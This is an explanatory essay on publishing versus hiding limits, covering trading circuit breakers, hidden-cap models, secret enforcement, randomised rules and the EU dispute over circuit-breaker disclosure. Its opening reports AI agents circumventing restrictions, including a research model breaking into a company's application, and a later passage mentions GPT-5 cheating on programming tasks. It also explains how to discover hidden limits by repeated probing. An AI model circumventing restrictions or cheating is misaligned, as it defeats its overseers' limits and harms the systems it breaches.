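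Even a large sample doesn't show how often a model circumvents the restrictions it meets if the rate is calculated over all its outputs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions (individual outputs). Suppose it did so in 90 of a million completions. The reported rate would be the same whether restrictions blocked the model 90,000 times and it got around one in a thousand, or blocked it only 180 times and it got around half.

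Anthropic's search for security incidents was larger still, covering about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Because it was designed to find serious breaches, it did not count agents that noticed a boundary and stopped, or those that crossed one without doing much damage. Such searches can also miss serious breaches. An earlier one, covering about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident.

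The public also rarely hears about models that hold back. The news covered the research model that ended its attack on the cloud account only because it broke into a company's application during the same run.

The companies also choose what to investigate and publish. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can interview employees and read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. With that access, investigators could randomly sample runs in which an agent met a restriction and record whether it stopped, asked for help or looked for a way around it.

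## Comparing published limits with hidden ones

Most of the evidence above comes from comparing behaviour with and without a limit. These comparisons can show whether traders and programs respond to a limit, but not whether keeping the number secret would have prevented the response. To find that out, researchers need to compare known limits with similar hidden ones.

### Volatility interruptions on two exchanges

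Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied volatility interruptions with both published and hidden thresholds. These are short breaks in continuous trading that begin automatically after a large price move. Clapham examined 3,271 of them on exchanges in Germany and Spain. If they had a magnet effect, trading should have become more aggressive, more active and more volatile as the price neared the trigger. Instead, all three gradually declined. Before interruptions set off by a falling price, price changes reversed direction. The results were the same for published and hidden thresholds, and for different levels of high-frequency trading.

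Comparing published limits with hidden ones helps separate the effect of the trigger from momentum. A price that has moved far enough to trigger an interruption may have momentum whether or not anyone knows where the trigger is. If the trigger itself made traders hurry, they should have hurried more where they could see it. Selection bias is also less of a concern than in other studies, because including only cases that ended in an interruption tends to make prices seem to accelerate, yet Clapham found a slowdown.

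It is unclear why trading slowed near hidden thresholds. Traders can hold back to avoid an interruption only if they have some idea of where the threshold is. They may have had a fairly good idea, because each interruption shows roughly how far the price could move that day, and a firm that kept records could have estimated the thresholds that an exchange didn't publish. If they had no idea, something else must have slowed trading, such as a shortage of new orders after a large move.

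With only two exchanges, the effect of disclosure is also hard to separate from other possible differences between them, such as the companies listed, the width of the thresholds and the length of the interruptions. For example, if interruptions were shorter where the thresholds were public, traders there would have had less reason to hurry, which could have hidden a real effect of publication. An exchange could run a cleaner test by publishing the thresholds for a random half of its shares and keeping the rest secret.

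Clapham argues that even short interruptions matter in markets where programs trade within fractions of a second. But they disrupt most traders much less than a closure for the rest of the day, and the students who faced a 30-second halt in the experiment by Ackert and colleagues didn't report hurrying either. Knowing a threshold is useful only to someone who would gain or lose by reaching it, like the speculators in Shenzhen. Clapham's result is good evidence that publishing the threshold for a brief interruption does little harm, but we can't infer much from it about limits like Shenzhen's.

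### A cap the trader can't see

A simple model shows what hiding a limit can change. Suppose a trader may send one order a day. The trader earns $1 per share if the exchange accepts the order and nothing if the exchange blocks it. If the trader knows that the exchange blocks orders above 100 shares, the best order is 100 shares.

Now suppose the trader knows only that the cap is somewhere between 80 and 120, with every value equally likely. An order for x shares in that range then earns, on average,

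x × (120 − x) / 40

An order for 80 always passes and earns $80, while an order for 100 passes half the time and earns $50 on average. Even raising the order from 80 to 81 is a mistake, because it adds $1 if the order passes but creates a 1 in 40 chance of earning nothing. The trader therefore sends 80.

The result depends on how uncertain the trader is. In each row of the table, the average cap is 100.

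| What the trader knows about the cap | Best order | Chance that it passes | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 100% | $100.00 |
| Between 90 and 110 | 90 | 100% | $90.00 |
| Between 80 and 120 | 80 | 100% | $80.00 |
| Between 60 and 140 | 70 | 87.5% | $61.25 |
| Between 50 and 150 | 75 | 75% | $56.25 |

A little uncertainty about the cap makes the trader cautious. With a lot of uncertainty, the only safe order is so small that the trader prefers to risk a larger one, so the best order in the last row is larger than the one in the row above. An exchange that hides its cap to make traders careful can therefore lead them to take more risk if it leaves them too uncertain.

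Secrecy doesn't remove the bunching in this model. Traders who would all have sent 100 now all send 80, because they share a belief about where the danger starts. The exchange could have got the same orders by publishing a cap of 80, without making anyone guess. Secrecy doesn't prevent splitting either. If a trader could send more than one order, two orders for 80 would pass under either version of the rule.

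The trader is cautious only because a blocked order earns nothing. If the exchange instead cut oversized orders down to the cap and filled the reduced order, the trader could send an order for 120 every day and earn $100 on average. Hiding the cap would then make no difference.

### Finding a hidden cap

A cap that never changes is hard to keep secret. If attempts are free, the trader can halve the range of possible caps with each one. Suppose the trader knows that the cap is between 80 and 120, the actual cap is 93, and the exchange accepts fractions of a share. The trader tries 100 (blocked), 90 (accepted), 95 (blocked), 92.5 (accepted), 93.75 (blocked) and 93.125 (blocked), and now knows that the cap is between 92.5 and 93.125. Six attempts narrow a range of 40 to less than 1 wherever the cap is.

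Halving is a poor method if each blocked order costs a day's earnings. Those six attempts would earn $182.50 over six days, while six safe orders for 80 would earn $480. It is better to start at 80 and add one share a day. The exchange then first blocks an order on the fifteenth day, at 94. By then the trader has earned $1,211, slightly more than the $1,200 from fifteen orders for 80, and can send 93 every day from then on. A patient trader can therefore find a fixed cap at almost no expense.

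The exchange can prevent this by drawing a new cap at random each day. The trader then can't infer today's cap from yesterday's accepted order, and 80 remains the best order. But this works only if the trader can't make many attempts in one day. Otherwise, the trader can use the first six attempts each morning to find the new cap.

Drawing a new cap for every attempt is worse still if failed attempts carry no penalty. The trader can keep sending an order for 119 shares, which has a one in 40 chance of passing, until it passes. After about 40 attempts on average, the trader has sold 119 shares, more than a public cap of 100 would have allowed in one order. A random limit therefore needs either a penalty for each failed attempt or a maximum number of failed attempts.

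Learning agents are well placed to find fixed limits because they train through repeated attempts. Hiding a fixed limit would delay such an agent only briefly, provided its algorithm learned from being blocked. A Q-learning agent that records only the executed action might never learn the limit, whether or not it was published.

### A hidden trigger for a trading halt

Secrecy works differently when the limit depends on the whole market. Suppose an exchange closes for the day if the market falls 7 per cent. When the market is down 5 per cent, everyone knows that a further fall of 2 percentage points will close it. If the trigger is hidden somewhere between 5 and 9 per cent, the market could close at any moment. Traders who fear a closure may rush to trade earlier than they would with a public trigger.

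As the market falls without closing, the remaining possibilities shrink. If every trigger in the range was equally likely to begin with, these are the chances that the next fall of 0.1 percentage points will close the market:

| Fall so far | Chance that the next 0.1 points close the market |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% |
| 7% | 5% |
| 8.5% | 20% |

A hidden trigger can also have a magnet effect, because the risk of a closure still grows as the market falls. The rush should be less concentrated at first, since no single price is the last chance to get out. But once the market has fallen 8.5 per cent, traders who know the trigger's range have almost as much reason to hurry as they would near a public one. To remove that incentive, the exchange would have to make a closure less harmful to them, for example by shortening it.

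### Secret checks

A rule-maker can publish a limit but hide how it enforces it. Drivers know the speed limit but not where the police are. The economist Edward Lazear analysed this choice in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006).

Suppose drivers value speeding at $10 a mile, and the police can watch only one mile of a ten-mile road. If the police announce which mile, drivers slow down there and speed on the other nine. If they keep it secret, drivers who speed have a one in ten chance of a fine on each mile. With a fine of $200, speeding costs $20 a mile on average, so drivers slow down everywhere. With a fine of $50, it costs only $5 a mile, so they speed everywhere, whereas an announcement would have slowed them down on the watched mile.

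| Fine | Miles driven slowly if the location is public | Miles driven slowly if it is secret |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 | 0 |
| $200 | 1 | 10 |

Lazear concluded that secrecy is better when enforcement is strong enough to influence behaviour everywhere, and announcements are better when it isn't. The same reasoning applies to exams. Students who learn easily should not be told which topics will come up, so that they study the whole course. Students who find learning very hard may give up if they have to study everything, so it can be better to tell them what to study.

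The police example is a stronger argument for secrecy than the hidden cap. The exchange could have got the same result by publishing a lower cap. The police with the larger fine have too few officers to watch all ten miles, so they can't slow drivers along the whole road by announcing any single location, but they can by keeping the location secret.

### Uncertain rewards and random rules

Secrecy can also help when people game a measure by concentrating on whatever it rewards. *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models an employer who needs work on two tasks, where only the employee knows which is easier. If the pay formula is public, the employee can put too much effort into the easier task.

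Suppose a shop assistant has ten hours to divide between serving customers and checking stock, and the shop pays $10 for each hour on either task. The assistant earns $100 however the hours are divided, so spends all ten on the easier task. If the shop instead tosses a coin at the end of the day and pays $20 an hour for whichever task comes up, ten hours on one task earns $200 or nothing, while five hours on each earns $100 for certain. An assistant who dislikes risk will divide the hours more evenly, unless one task is much easier than the other.

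Ederer, Holden and Meyer found that this kind of uncertainty produces more balanced effort but makes the employee bear more risk for the same amount of work. The uncertainty is more likely to be worthwhile if the employer badly needs both tasks done and the employee only slightly prefers one to the other.

The coin toss might have no effect on a program. Ten hours on one task still earn $100 on average, so an optimiser that maximises only its average return gains nothing by dividing its time. Many reinforcement-learning agents work this way and would still choose the easier task. A method that works on people because they dislike risk would need a separate test on learning agents.

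*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) considers random decisions. Suppose a college wants to give $1,000 grants to students with a true score of at least 100. Students can raise their scores by buying coaching that costs $100 a point and teaches them nothing useful. If the college publishes a cut-off of 100, students with true scores between 90 and 100 can profit by paying to reach it. The college can restore accuracy by raising the cut-off to 110, because then only students with a true score above 100 have a reason to pay. But those students already deserved the grant, and they now waste up to $1,000 each on coaching to get it.

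Now suppose a student who scores 90 has no chance of a grant, and the chance rises steadily to 100 per cent at a score of 110. Each extra point raises the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth $50 on average. Coaching costs $100 a point, so nobody buys it. The random rule replaces the notch with a gentle slope, but the college now makes mistakes. A student who scores 105 has a one-in-four chance of missing out, and one who scores 95 has the same chance of getting a grant.

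Braverman and Garg showed that the best rule must include some randomness if the aim is to make accurate decisions without qualified people wasting resources. They also found that the college has to commit itself to the random rule. Once students stop buying coaching, their scores are no longer inflated, and the college would do better to give a grant to everyone above 100. But if students expect the college to do that, they will start paying for coaching again.

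The college can publish the odds as long as it doesn't reveal the draw in advance. The same is true of the partly random trading halts that Subrahmanyam modelled. A rule-maker can explain exactly how a random limit works without giving people a precise number to aim at.

### What secrecy costs

In the first model, the trader sold 80 shares under a hidden cap that averaged 100. If the exchange had no objection to orders of 100, the trader held back 20 shares needlessly. This loss falls on people who are trying to comply, since someone who intends to break the rule anyway has less reason to care what the cap is.

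A hidden cap also puts occasional traders at a disadvantage. A firm that trades every day can reach a fixed cap of 93 shares in fifteen days by gradually increasing its orders, and then benefit for years. A person who trades once a year will still be sending 80 shares long after the firm has learned to send 93. A large firm can also tolerate more blocked orders and pool the results from all its traders. Publishing the cap would give occasional traders the same information without the trial and error.

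A hidden cap is valuable, so somebody may leak or sell it, a risk that publishing the cap removes. Staff at the exchange know the cap, and its software suppliers and regulators may too. If the exchange draws a new cap between 80 and 120 each day, a trader with an inside source earns $100 a day on average, while honest traders earn $80. The exchange may not notice, because an order just under the cap looks the same whether the trader was informed or lucky.

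People also can't plan around a rule they can't see, or easily contest how it is applied. A trader whose order for 85 shares is blocked doesn't know whether the cap was below 85 that day, the software made an error, or the exchange treats some customers better than others. The exchange can reduce this problem by filing each day's cap with a regulator in the morning and publishing it after the close. Traders could then check every decision, and if the caps were independent from day to day, the published ones wouldn't help them predict the next.

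Secrecy also does harm if people or programs break a rule because they don't know exactly what it forbids. GPT-5, for example, almost stopped cheating on short programming tasks when Zhong and colleagues gave it stricter instructions. Nobody can follow a hidden rule except by luck. Stating a prohibition differs from publishing a numerical threshold, though, because "do not cheat" gives the model no number to approach. Rule-makers who fear gaming can often explain what a rule forbids, and why, without revealing how they check for violations.

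### Europe's dispute over circuit breakers

In 2024 and 2025, European exchanges and regulators argued over how much traders should know about circuit breakers. A revised EU directive required exchanges to tell the public what kinds of circumstances lead to a halt and what principles they use to set the main technical parameters. ESMA, which had to fill in the details, proposed among other things that exchanges publish information at least once a year on how often, or in what way, their circuit breakers had been triggered.

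ESMA's Securities and Markets Stakeholder Group, which advises the regulator, objected in October 2024 to an explanatory passage in the draft that it read as forbidding exchanges to publish their parameters. The group argued that the directive requires exchanges to disclose the principles but doesn't stop them from disclosing more, and that derivatives exchanges commonly publish the parameters already. FESE (2024), the federation of European securities exchanges, also asked for exchanges to be free to publish further parameters.

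By contrast, the stakeholder group wanted exchanges to keep confidential how often their circuit breakers fire. It argued that the public would find the numbers hard to interpret and might decide that they were too high or too low. Exchanges would then have to consider public opinion when setting their circuit breakers, which would distract them from keeping markets fair and orderly. The concern is that exchanges, rather than traders, would game the figures. For example, an exchange judged by its number of halts could widen its thresholds to reduce that number, even if tighter ones would work better. If ESMA insisted on publication, the group wanted only national regulators to publish the figures, in extraordinary circumstances and with an explanation.

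ESMA reported in April 2025 that some other respondents had warned that too much detail about past triggering could lead to manipulative trading strategies. Its summary doesn't describe these strategies, but the hidden-cap model suggests one way the data could help a manipulator. Each halt gives a trader the result of a test that someone else ran, so with enough dates, times and prices, the trader could estimate a threshold that the exchange had kept secret. An annual total would be much less useful for this than a list of individual halts. By contrast, one respondent wanted exchanges to announce every trigger on their websites in real time.

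ESMA dropped the requirement to publish information on triggering. Exchanges would instead send qualitative information about it to their national regulators. The explanatory passage in the final draft states that exchanges "are not mandated to disclose to the general public detailed information about the parameters". Exchanges may therefore keep these parameters secret, but the passage no longer reads as a ban on publishing them. The stakeholder group and FESE largely got what they had asked for on this point.

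The draft still treats the two main kinds of circuit breaker differently. An exchange must publish the boundaries of a price collar. For a trading halt, it must explain the mechanism, give examples of triggers and provide information about the reference price, but the list of required disclosures doesn't include the exact trigger. One reason may be that traders need to know a collar's boundaries to place orders that can go through. They could also find those boundaries quickly by trial and error, whereas a halt may fire so rarely that they get few chances to learn its trigger.

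Even a published threshold may not be the one in force. The draft requires exchanges to warn the public, where applicable, that they may adapt some parameters to market conditions. In its original proposal, ESMA explained that an exchange might do this before it could update its website. Traders would therefore be most likely to have an outdated threshold in a turbulent market, when it matters most.

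The fears that ESMA summarised were about how traders might misuse the information, not about cases in which they had. Clapham's results don't settle whether those fears are justified, because they concern public thresholds, not detailed records of past halts.

### What the EU has adopted since

The European Commission had three months from April 2025 to decide on ESMA's draft. *ESMA's Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*, a summary by the law firm CMS, describes the changes since the consultation as relatively minor and technical. The Commission then postponed many technical standards in financial law until at least October 2027. The standard on circuit breakers isn't on the list in CMS's *Commission letter on de-prioritisation of financial services level 2*. In November 2025, a table in *MiFIR and MiFID II review*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, still listed the standard as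 "ESMA final report published" and showed no further delay.

ESMA submitted three standards in the same report, and the Commission has dealt with them separately. It postponed the standard on notifications by systematic internalisers. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reports that the standard on caps for certain kinds of share trading took effect on 21 June 2026, but that standard contains no rules on circuit breakers. Until the circuit-breaker standard applies, exchanges remain under the older rules and ESMA's existing guidance.
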